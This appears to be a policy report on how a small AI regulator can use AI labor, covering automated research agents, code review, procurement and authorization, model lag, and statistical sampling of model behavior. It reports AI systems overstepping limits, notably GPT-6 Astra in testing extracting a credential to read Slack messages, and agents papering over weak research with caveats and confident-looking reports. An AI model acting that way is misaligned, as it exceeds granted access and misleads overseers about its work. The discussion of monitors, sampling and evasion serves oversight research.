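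Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power and web access. They handled all the engineering except one software bug, which the researchers patched. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the original papers' authors graded the agents' two papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both outright, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

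The agents began with ideas much like the human authors' but dropped them after small, weak experiments. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When AI reviewers criticized the research design, the agents added caveats to their claims but did not change the design.

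One of these mistakes would be especially dangerous in a safety agency. An agent found that a few signals inside the model failed to detect unfamiliar data and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, a human co-author, called this "a huge leap". An agency's AI system could similarly conclude from a few weak tests that a model lacks some dangerous ability, and its report might look thorough.

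Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. They also had their own preferred approach to each question. But the grades were not close to acceptance, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost all the same weaknesses when it was run on one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

### How quickly the boundary is moving

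Developers' own records suggest that AI's share of research work is growing fast. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that over half of the tasks the company's agents completed successfully in the previous six months, among those that would take a person four to eight hours, had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output, and people continued to set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

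TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reported newer figures in November 2026. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23 to 46 percent for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 percent for four-to-eight-hour tasks. If AI could take over 35 percent of an agency's hours and k were 20, G would be about 1.5. That is probably a low estimate, because AI can also save time on tasks that need some human help. However, OpenAI's researchers have better tools than most regulators, and the company estimated these success rates itself.

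The same figures suggest that oversight tasks can't be divided simply into technical work for AI and judgment for people. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 69 percent of communication tasks and 58 percent of analytical ones, but only 43 percent of tasks in building research infrastructure. Their success rate was 79 percent at monitoring training runs, compared with 25 percent at writing the software that serves models to users. An agency should test AI on its own tasks before assuming that the technical ones are the easiest to hand over. TechRadar also notes that work agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

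### When people cannot read everything

At software companies, AI already produces work faster than people can check it. Programmers submit changes to shared code as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone uses the new code. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) applies to this process an old idea from factory management, that speeding up one step does not raise output if a later step is the bottleneck. It cites data from a vendor, Faros AI, showing that teams with high AI use merged 98 percent more pull requests while review time rose 91 percent.

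Better evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's technology chief set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. By April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3. The study compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using colleagues whose AI use had not changed to account for other causes. Its main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5, though some other methods gave smaller effects.

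The firm kept up with its growing output largely by having people review a smaller share of it. Its total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

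This may have been a sensible choice for the firm. Programmers did not undo changes more often than before, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects. A regulator would have less reassurance, because a safety claim it wrongly accepted may cause no visible trouble until someone gets hurt, whereas bad code often fails soon after people start using it.

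Software engineers disagree about whether people should review code written by AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one side that sees human review as the obstacle to AI's promised gains and another that wants people to remain accountable at every step. One company, StrongDM, instructs its agents that people must not review the code. An agency could similarly let AI sort incident reports without a person reviewing each one, provided that it checks a sample of the results. It could not skip human review when it orders a company to withdraw a model, because it has to defend the order.

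### Talking like a specialist and working like one

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field competently with its specialists, from contributory expertise, the ability to do the specialists' work. After many years among physicists searching for gravitational waves, Collins could answer written questions about the subject well enough to pass as one of them, though he could not have built a detector.

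Interactional expertise is very useful to a regulator because an official who has it can ask a developer's engineers why they left out a test and recognize an evasive answer. AI can help officials acquire it by explaining terms, summarizing papers and suggesting questions. AI systems can also question engineers directly, and the graders in the NeurIPS study were impressed by the agents' literature reviews. But Collins and Evans think people acquire this expertise through long contact with specialists, who pass on much that nobody writes down. A model trained mainly on published text will have less information about a developer's unpublished problems than the developer's staff.

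AI now supplies part of contributory expertise as well. Agents that repair their own computing environment and run hundreds of experiments are doing specialists' work, and the best methods in the alignment study were useful results. But AI lacks the ability to tell promising ideas from dead ends and finished answers from weak ones. An agency could reasonably ask AI to build and run a test that a specialist has designed, but letting AI decide what to test would be risky.

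An agency without specialists may not notice the difference between good and bad AI work. Laypeople often recognize an expert by how confidently and precisely the person talks, and AI systems can write that way about work they have done badly.

### Dividing judgment or automating it

People who are more optimistic about AI can reply that judgment is less special than it looks, because an agency can divide a hard judgment into smaller questions and check each one. Suppose a developer argues that its model would not help a novice make a biological weapon. The agency could ask the following:

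- Did the developer run its tests correctly?
- Did the tests bring out the best the model can do?
- Did they cover the hardest steps in making a weapon?
- Do the model's safeguards hold?
- Is the remaining risk small enough to accept?

AI could rerun the tests, try to get better performance out of the model and attack the safeguards. It could also help with the question about the hardest steps, but a biologist would have to judge the answer. The last question has no right answer to check against. Specialists could then concentrate on those two questions instead of all five, which would raise p.

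The list of questions may be incomplete. If nobody asks whether the model would help a trained scientist, for example, the agency could approve a dangerous model even if every answer is correct. Drawing up the list therefore also requires human judgment, although an agency can reuse a good list for later models.

The alignment study offers some support for a bolder version of the reply, that AI could make the judgments itself. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs with a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The human ideas made no difference to the results. But the agents in both groups worked toward benchmarks that people had chosen, so the experiment does not show that AI can choose what to measure.

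The NeurIPS study is a more direct test because the agents submitted their drafts to AI reviewers. The AI reviews raised many of the same criticisms as the human graders, and the agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. This suggests that AI may be better at recognizing poor research than at avoiding it. However, both papers were bad, so a system that rejected everything would have done equally well. The AI reviews also listed the most damaging flaws alongside many minor ones, while an agency needs to know which flaw is serious enough to stop a release.

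*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that on tasks that are hard to supervise, AI systems can produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone. The paper is about AI safety research, but the problem also applies to assessing a developer's safety argument, where there is no known correct answer to check against and reviewers may all miss the same error.

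A second AI reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose each of two systems misses one serious flaw in ten. Together they will miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are independent, but still one in ten if they always miss the same flaws. Two models trained on much the same text may be closer to the second case.

An agency can test an AI's judgment on past cases where experts now agree on the answer, or on safety arguments in which researchers have planted flaws. Good results would be a reason to give AI more of the work, at least for flaws like those in the test. People would still need to look for unfamiliar flaws.

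### Reasons and responsibility

Officials would still have a duty to explain their decisions even if an AI system had excellent judgment. The EU's institutions must state the reasons for their legal acts, and American courts can set aside an agency's decision if they find it arbitrary. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) traces this duty to the principle in political theory that an authority should be able to justify its decisions with reasons that the people bound by them can understand. Holding someone accountable also requires a body that can see what they did, demand a justification and impose consequences.

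Suppose the Commission ordered a company to withdraw a model because an AI system had rated it dangerous. The company would ask a court to examine the grounds for the order. The rating would not help the Commission much unless an official could explain the evidence behind it and why that evidence justified withdrawal. AI could help draft the explanation, but if it wrote a plausible one after the order was issued, the court might be reviewing reasons that no official had considered.

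In *State v. Loomis*, which Rost discusses, the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided how far judges may rely on such a rating. The case concerned COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The court let judges consult COMPAS but not make it the determining factor in a sentence, and it required written warnings about the program's limits. Sentencing differs from regulating a company, but an agency could adopt a similar rule, under which AI advises and a named official decides.

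Such a rule protects people only if the official actually makes the decision. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report to a US federal body that studies how agencies work, warns that adding a "human in the loop" is unsatisfactory because human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful. The software firm shows how review can become a formality without anyone intending it. As the workload grew, the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

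Officials could instead decide in advance when to trust a system and then rely on it for individual cases. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* describes a hypothetical law on exporting models that could help people make pathogens. An automated system would determine which models the law covered. The law would take effect only after the commerce secretary found that the system wrongly included no more than 1 percent of models and wrongly excluded no more than 1 percent. The system would also have to produce a summary that a person could review.

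This arrangement would let a few officials cover many models while keeping someone responsible for the choice of system. But to measure a 1 percent error rate, the secretary would need many models for which experts already knew the right answer. Few frontier models exist, and experts may disagree about how much help they give. The arrangement would suit high-volume tasks such as sorting reports much better than a decision about one unusual model.

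Where officials do check each case, they need enough time. If AI gives an analyst 20 reports a week and each takes four hours to check properly, she has 80 hours of work. In a 40-hour week, she can check half of them properly or give each one half the time it needs. The agency could track how often analysts change the AI's findings, but a low rate could mean that the system is accurate or that analysts aren't reading closely. To find out which, it could have a second analyst redo a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's version. The hours this takes count as checking time, so they lower k.

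## Buying and authorizing frontier AI inside a government agency

An agency that has decided which tasks to give to AI still needs permission to use it. An American official can try a new model at home the day it comes out. But at work, she can't lawfully give it a developer's confidential test results until her agency has bought it, accepted its security risks, reviewed how it will handle private data, approved the use and trained her. Different officials control these steps, and a small unit depends on its parent department for most of them.

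### What has to happen before an analyst can use a model

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates prices for the whole federal government and lists suppliers in a catalog called the Multiple Award Schedule. An agency that orders from the schedule doesn't have to run a full competition of its own. GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the schedule in August 2025.

Security authorization usually takes longer. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews cloud services at three levels, Low, Moderate and High, depending on how much harm a breach would do. A service storing a list of ways to get past a model's safeguards would probably need at least Moderate. Classified files need a separate approval. After a service passes FedRAMP, an agency official still has to sign an authority to operate, accepting the remaining risk of using it there. A 2022 law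 lets that official presume that FedRAMP's assessment is adequate, but the agency still makes the decision, as Developments Today's *OpenAI Clears a Key Federal Security Milestone* points out.

The next step is the data-protection review. Under the E-Government Act of 2002, agencies must assess the privacy risks of new systems that handle information about identifiable people. A frontier AI regulator needs to do this thoroughly because a developer's logs may contain the conversations of millions of users. Federal employees can also go to prison for disclosing a company's trade secrets without legal authority. If an agency uses Claude to read OpenAI's internal documents, it may be passing OpenAI's secrets to a service run by Anthropic, a competitor. The agency can reduce this risk by running Claude on another company's cloud and forbidding Anthropic to keep the data, but it may also need OpenAI's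 consent.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. GSA (2025) cited both when it announced its first agreement with Anthropic. Under M-25-21, agencies must test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, train its operators and keep people in charge of it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Sorting incident reports would probably not count, but rating a model might if an agency used the rating as its main reason for restricting that model. Under M-25-22, agencies must avoid depending on one supplier, and suppliers may not train commercial models on an agency's nonpublic data without the agency's explicit consent.

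Training can be quick by comparison. In a Utah pilot, 34 programmers at ten state agencies received Claude Code, a programming tool, and 80 percent had it working within 30 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026). After four weeks, 71 percent reported saving at least 20 hours, an eighth of a full-time month. These are the supplier's figures. Learning to judge a model's analysis of a safety argument would take longer than installing a programming tool.

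### From GPT-5's release to authorized use

OpenAI's service for businesses shows how long authorization can take, even on a fast track. In 2025, FedRAMP began a quicker process called 20x, which relies more on automated evidence of security and less on long documents. That August, GSA (2025) announced that FedRAMP would prioritize AI services that federal agencies wanted and whose makers could meet the pilot's requirements within two months of qualifying.

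| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| 25 August 2025 | GSA announces the fast track for AI |
| Early November 2025 | Planned Low authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise |
| January 2026 | GSA's revised estimate for the first three AI services at Low |
| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
| 27 April 2026 | OpenAI announces Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its programming interface |

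FedRAMP's priority list, which gave the November target, put ChatGPT Enterprise first. By the end of the year, GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) listed the first three Low authorizations as expected in January. FedRAMP (2025) planned to finish the next pilot phase by 31 March, and OpenAI (2026) announced its Moderate authorization four weeks after that date.

ChatGPT Enterprise received Moderate authorization 263 days, or almost 38 weeks, after GPT-5's release. The best models changed repeatedly during that wait. The research group Epoch AI maintains an index that combines many benchmarks into one measure of model ability. The lead on this index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and a model typically kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The wait for authorization was more than five times as long. GPT-5 scores 150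 on the index, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released four days before the authorization, scores about 161, according to Epoch AI.

In some respects, this comparison makes the government look slower than it was. Agencies could already reach OpenAI models through Microsoft's government cloud, so the 38 weeks measure the wait for OpenAI's own product. FedRAMP also authorizes a service rather than a single model, so once the service has passed, its maker can add newer models without starting again, and the next one might reach agencies within days. Agencies also don't have to meet a seven-week deadline. The Decoder notes that the jumps between leading models have become smaller, so an agency that misses one leader loses little.

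In other respects the example understates the delay. Each agency's own authority to operate, data review and training come after FedRAMP's decision. The delay is also measured from public release, when the developer's staff may already have been using the model for months.

Anthropic's authorizations were more uneven. GSA began offering both Claude Enterprise and Claude for Government in August 2025. Anthropic made Claude for Government generally available at the High level on 30 September 2026, but four weeks later Claude Enterprise was still waiting for Moderate authorization, even though agencies had been able to buy it for more than a year. Listing a product in the catalog is much easier than clearing it for sensitive files, and an agency that counts purchases as adoption could overlook whether a product has been cleared.

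The fast track removed one serious obstacle. An AI company used to need a federal agency to sponsor it before it could enter the process, and GSA planned to drop that requirement. This helps small units most, because few could spare the staff to sponsor a company. Authorizations have so far come later than the program's own targets, but eight months from the launch of a new track to Moderate authorization is still quick for a process that has often taken more than a year.

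### Paying by the token

Many agencies first got frontier AI almost free through the 2025 agreement, which offered Claude for $1 per agency according to GSA's announcement, or $1 per user according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes that offer as already extended. It was due to end on 31 October 2026. Under its replacement, agencies get a 40 percent discount and pay by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. OpenAI has a 27-month agreement with a 50 percent discount, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026).

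Metered pricing lets a testing team pay for a burst of work when a new model arrives and nothing in quiet months, but it makes the year's bill hard to predict. Gartner analysts complain that suppliers do not explain clearly how they count tokens, and Tracy Woo of Forrester warns that a few heavy users can account for most of the cost, according to The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026). A team that attacks models with automated prompts would be among the heaviest users in any department.

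Each automated researcher in the alignment study cost $4 an hour. At that rate, running 100 agents day and night would cost $9,600 a day, or about $3.5 million a year, which is 35 percent of CAISI's appropriation for fiscal 2026. If the full discount applied, the annual cost would still be about $2.1 million.

Federal budget law is poorly suited to buying frontier AI. Congress gives most agencies money for one fiscal year, which ends on 30 September, and they generally have to commit it by then to needs that arise in that year. An agency that saves money for a model expected in September may lose that money if the developer postpones the release to October. If Congress is late with the next budget, a stopgap law usually holds agencies to the previous year's spending rate and keeps them from starting new projects.

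Overspending is more serious because the Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit or spend more than Congress has provided. The agency must report any violation to the president and Congress, and a knowing violation is a crime. A manager with a metered account therefore needs a hard cap that stops the work before the money runs out. If the cap takes effect halfway through a search for dangerous behavior, the agency will have only a partial evaluation when the developer is ready to release the model.

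Gifts could fill the gap, but the same Act bars most voluntary services. The rule exists mainly because a volunteer might later demand payment, so an agency can usually accept free work if the giver waives payment in writing beforehand. A second rule is harder to avoid. An agency needs a law that permits it to accept as a gift what its budget is supposed to pay for, because such a gift adds to its budget without Congress's approval.

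The American testing center is better placed here than most agencies because it is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory in the Commerce Department. Congress normally lets NIST keep its research money until it is spent, so the center can probably carry funds from one year to the next. The Commerce Department may accept gifts of property, and federal laboratories may accept services, staff and money from companies under cooperative research agreements. Such an agreement could cover free model access for joint testing. The center is still subject to the ban on overspending, and it could lose some of its laboratory powers if the government moved it out of NIST.

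Even a lawful gift creates a problem for a regulator. A testing body that relies on credits from Anthropic has a reason to avoid a quarrel with the company, which can let the credits run out. Even ordinary customers can't count on an introductory price, as the price rise after the $1 offer shows.

### When the government banned Claude

Early in 2026, federal agencies lost a widely used model over a contract dispute unrelated to its performance. The Pentagon had a contract with Anthropic under which Claude became the first frontier model approved for use on classified networks. According to Mondaq's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic to give up contractual limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use Of Anthropic Products* reports the Pentagon's position that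 it must be free to use technology it has bought for any lawful purpose, and that suppliers can't decide which missions that technology may serve.

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, the first time it had applied that label to an American firm. GSA removed Anthropic from its schedule and from USAi, its website that offers agencies several AI models. Many agencies acted before the six months were up. The Treasury, NASA and the Office of Personnel Management soon told FedScoop that they had stopped using Claude or planned to. The International Trade Administration, which like CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, said the same.

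The State Department's chatbot, StateChat, shows how a sudden switch can leave an agency with a weaker model and older data. The department replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which moved the chatbot's data cutoff back from June 2025 to May 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). GPT-4.1 was almost 11 months old at the time and scores about nine points lower than Sonnet 4.5 on Epoch's index, a gap slightly larger than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A frontier AI regulator that made the same switch would have had a tool whose data ended before the EU's AI Act came into force. The department described the choice as temporary, according to Geo News' *US State Department switches to OpenAI*, and better OpenAI models were already on the market.

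Anthropic sued, and Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco paused the ban on 26 March but gave the government seven days to appeal (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, 2026). GSA restored Anthropic's products on 3 April, five weeks after removing them (GSA, 2026). Federal workers were soon logging back in (Swift, *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction*, 2026).

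The courts have since disagreed because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. In August the California court found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed that request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

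In the meantime, civilian agencies have returned to Claude. The Department of Health and Human Services told its staff in March to use other companies' models, and in October it announced plans to award Anthropic a contract without competition. Anthropic reports that weekly users of Claude for Government have grown about eightfold since February. The ban therefore did little lasting damage to civilian use, but a testing body that lost a tool for five weeks could be without it for the entire time it has to examine a model before release. An agency can protect itself by keeping a second authorized model ready and testing it regularly on its own tasks. A small unit would need extra money and staff time to do this.

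### The case for the rules

A regulator of frontier AI has unusually good reasons to protect its files, which may include unreleased test results, flaws that attackers could exploit and details that would help a competitor. A leak could cause some of the harm the regulator exists to prevent, and developers might stop sharing information voluntarily.

In its reasoning about supply chains, the appeals court accepted that Claude was "subject to manipulation" because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates to it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government's version after delivery. The law firm objects that almost any supplier could fail such a broad test. This is a strong objection for ordinary purchases, but if a regulator uses Claude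 to investigate Anthropic, the supplier has an interest in the findings, and the regulator may be unable to tell a biased answer from a poor one. Using another company's model for that investigation would be a sensible precaution.

Fair purchasing rules protect agencies from bargains that become expensive later. Once staff have built their work around one model, the agency will find it hard to switch, even if the price rises. Open competition also makes it harder for officials to reward or punish a company for its politics.

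These reasons justify checking a service thoroughly once, but they give less support to repeating much of the check at every agency or making a testing team guess how many tokens it will need. A small regulator would lose little protection if it accepted another agency's security review and had multi-year funding.

### Britain and the European Union

British departments can also buy through central agreements, but Britain has no equivalent of FedRAMP to authorize cloud services for all of them. Each department decides what risks to accept, with guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI can therefore move quickly if its parent department agrees, though it must still assess the risks to personal data. Parliament sets spending limits every year, and a department that exceeds them must ask Parliament to approve the excess afterward.

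The EU's AI Office depends on the European Commission's contracts, computer systems and security rules. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which polices the EU's own institutions, found that even the Commission's use of ordinary office software, Microsoft 365, broke data-protection law. The supervisor closed the case in July 2025, after the Commission changed its arrangements with Microsoft. The AI Act also requires the Office to protect the trade secrets it obtains from developers, so its enforcement files are among the hardest to put into an outside company's model.

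### How slow adoption shows

Surveys suggest that public bodies were late to adopt generative AI. In late 2024 Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing to governments, surveyed 839 people who make technology decisions for public agencies, schools, hospitals and charities. Only 12 percent said their organization had adopted generative AI, and two-thirds had found adoption difficult. In a national survey of American adults from about the same time, more than 28 percent used it for work. The difference is only a rough sign of a gap, because the first figure is for adoption by organizations and the second is for use by individuals.

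Use has grown quickly since. Anthropic counts about 500 federal, state and local organizations that use Claude and estimates that use by federal civilian agencies has grown 20-fold in a year. However, an agency can have many active users and still get little help with oversight. Its staff may be using an old model, as at the State Department, or may have a good one that they are allowed to use only for emails and public documents.

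Security rules can also block a tool entirely. GSA reportedly wanted the code editor Cursor for its own programmers but chose another product because Cursor's maker had no plans to seek FedRAMP authorization. If a regulator can't get a tool, its staff might use a weaker approved one or, worse, put confidential material into a personal account.

An agency could detect these problems by recording the release date of the best model its analysts may use and the share of its confidential files they may put into it. If the model is a year old or the share is close to zero, the agency has little AI labor for the work it was set up to do, no matter how many accounts it has bought.

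## When developers have better models and more computing power

An agency that has bought a good AI model and cleared it for use still has two disadvantages. Developers use their best models before anyone else can (the model lag), and they can afford to run far more copies of them (the compute asymmetry). These disadvantages need different remedies. If Anthropic lets an agency try a new model early, the lag shrinks, but the agency still can't pay for many copies. Congress could double the agency's budget so that it can run more copies, but only of models it can already get.

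### How long an agency waits

Anthropic gave its own staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. In April it gave access to only a few partners. On 9 June it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of a newer model. An agency that relied on ordinary commercial products would therefore have waited 15 weeks for a model as good as the one Anthropic's staff had in February. By then the staff had probably been using the newer model for some time.

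OpenAI has not published the date when its staff first used GPT-6 Astra. The public learned on 7 August 2026, from Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), that the company was holding the model back because of its hacking ability. The news site Forkast reported that OpenAI was working with AISI and other government agencies on further tests. By 1 September the US government was in a small group of "alpha testers" with full access to Astra's cyber abilities, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organizations, and that paying ChatGPT users and outside programmers would follow within days. The public therefore waited at least four weeks, and probably longer, after OpenAI's staff had the model.

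| | Developer's staff | Government testers | Paying customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | By April | 9 June, as a newer model |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before 7 August 2026 | August | From 3 September |

Government testers got both models before the public did, but permission to test a model doesn't necessarily cover using it for other work. A tester who is allowed to test how well Mythos can hack may not be allowed to use it to read a rival developer's safety report. An American agency also has to wait for security authorization before using a model for that kind of work. OpenAI's business service received this authorization 263 days after GPT-5 came out.

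Early testers also cannot always properly test the version that reaches the public. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards before release, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. The delay probably gave AISI more time to test the model. But any agency that needed the public version had to wait longer, while OpenAI's staff could already use Astra under restrictions.

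Governments can also delay regulators' access to models. In spring 2026, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more organizations access to Mythos, seemingly for fear that malicious users would gain its hacking abilities. A foreign regulator that wanted access would have had to persuade both the White House and Anthropic.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, roughly limit how far an agency's models lag behind a developer's. AISI found in 2026 that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. An agency can use an open-weight model without the developer's consent. The full lag is longer than these figures, though, because they count from a closed model's release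 and leave out the time its developer used it privately.

### What the lag costs

AISI tracks progress by the length of the longest cyber task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This length has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. If the trend is steady, a developer whose model is t months ahead of the agency's can give it tasks 2^(t/4.7) times as long. The tasks would be 1.7 times as long with a lead of 15 weeks, 2.8 times with a lead of seven months, and 3.6 times if the agency waits 263 days for authorization.

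These numbers come from narrow cyber tasks. The lag may matter less for summarizing documents, and it probably matters more for work that needs a lot of computing power. When AISI raised one recent model's budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the length of task it could handle rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones. A developer with the newest model and the money for long runs therefore has a larger advantage than the lag alone would give it.

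### When both sides use AI

Suppose an agency has La hours of skilled work and a developer has Ld, and AI multiplies what they get from those hours by ka and kd. The agency's output as a share of the developer's is then

R = (La × ka) / (Ld × kd)

If ka and kd rise by the same factor, R does not change. The table applies this to an agency with 40 analysts and a developer with 1,000 researchers. It measures output by the number of people who would be needed to produce it without AI.

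| | Agency's output | Developer's output | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither uses AI | 40 | 1,000 | 4% |
| AI triples both | 120 | 3,000 | 4% |
| ka = 1.5, kd = 3 | 60 | 3,000 | 2% |
| ka = 3, kd = 1.5 | 120 | 1,500 | 8% |

Parity would require AI to help the agency 25 times as much as it helps the developer. Even if the developer used no AI at all, the agency would need a ka of 25. To reach that, it would have to give AI the tasks that take up at least 96 percent of its staff's working hours, and 96 percent would be enough only if AI did those tasks instantly. AI labor is therefore very unlikely to bring a small agency to parity with a developer that also uses AI.

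Whether the agency has enough capacity depends on how its output compares with the work its checks require, not with the developer's output. Suppose the 40 analysts work 64,000 hours a year and checking every important claim would take 100,000 hours without AI. On their own, the analysts can cover 64 percent of that work. In the third row of the table, they cover 96 percent with AI, even though the agency falls further behind the developer.

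This conclusion fails if the checking required grows as fast as the developer's output. It may grow more slowly, because each new model raises many of the same questions about weapons, hacking and loss of control. Some checks have also become much easier to automate. The CORE-Bench test requires an AI system to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the test 15 months later. An agency with a developer's code and data could have AI rerun the analysis behind a safety claim, though a successful rerun would not show that the developer had run the right experiment.

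But individual claims are getting more expensive to check. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that would take a person an hour and billions for one that would take a week. An agency could find models' limits cheaply when they could manage only short tasks, but now it has to pay for long attempts, many of which will fail.

Developers have so far gained less from AI than their use of it might suggest. Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning that it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Yet Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company did not believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. The Decoder reported that human code review had become the bottleneck there. If an agency gave AI 60 percent of its work hours, and AI did that work at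 20 times human speed, the agency would have a ka of 2.3 and might even gain slightly on Anthropic.

That comparison overstates the agency's position, because the pace of research also depends on computing power, and each researcher's output may have risen more than the pace did. The figure may also soon be out of date, since Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February. Anthropic describes one possible future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If only developers reached that point, R would fall to almost zero.

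### Checking with a small sample

An agency can often find a problem without repeating much of the developer's work. Suppose the problem occurs in a fraction f of a model's responses. Each response is free of it with probability 1 − f, so if the agency draws n responses at random, the chance of catching at least one case is

1 − (1 − f)^n

This formula does not include the developer's size, so a random sample of 3,000 is as informative about a model with a billion users as about one with a million.

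| How often the problem occurs | Random samples needed for a 95 percent chance of catching it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million |

OpenAI's tests of Astra show how much effort this could save. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the company simulated 54,218 programming tasks of the kind its staff give to AI, and its monitors flagged 34 of Astra's runs for more serious misbehavior. In one case, Astra extracted a password-like credential and used it to read Slack messages. At that rate, about one task in 1,600, an agency would need roughly 4,800 random tasks, less than a tenth of what OpenAI ran, to have a 95 percent chance of including a flagged case.

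The agency also has to recognize the problem when it sees it. If its reviewers notice only half of the cases, it needs about twice as many samples. AI could read every sample and pass the suspicious ones to people, but if the AI never recognizes a certain kind of misbehavior, more samples won't help.

### Where sampling fails

Finding very rare problems requires very large random samples, and some rare problems are serious enough to matter. In August 2026 Anthropic's monitors screened more than a billion decisions by its internal agents and blocked about one in 47,000, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An outside checker would need to sample about 141,000 decisions at random for a 95 percent chance of seeing one that the monitors blocked. If one action in a billion were catastrophic, a sample of that size would almost certainly not include it.

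The formula also assumes that the agency draws the sample at random, which depends on its access to the developer's records. A separate Anthropic system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 of the most urgent to people. A3 could read 50 cases a week, but they would be the ones Anthropic's system selected as most urgent, and a developer that wanted to mislead A3 could make the selection look much better. To find out what the system misses, A3 would need a random sample of the transcripts that were not flagged.

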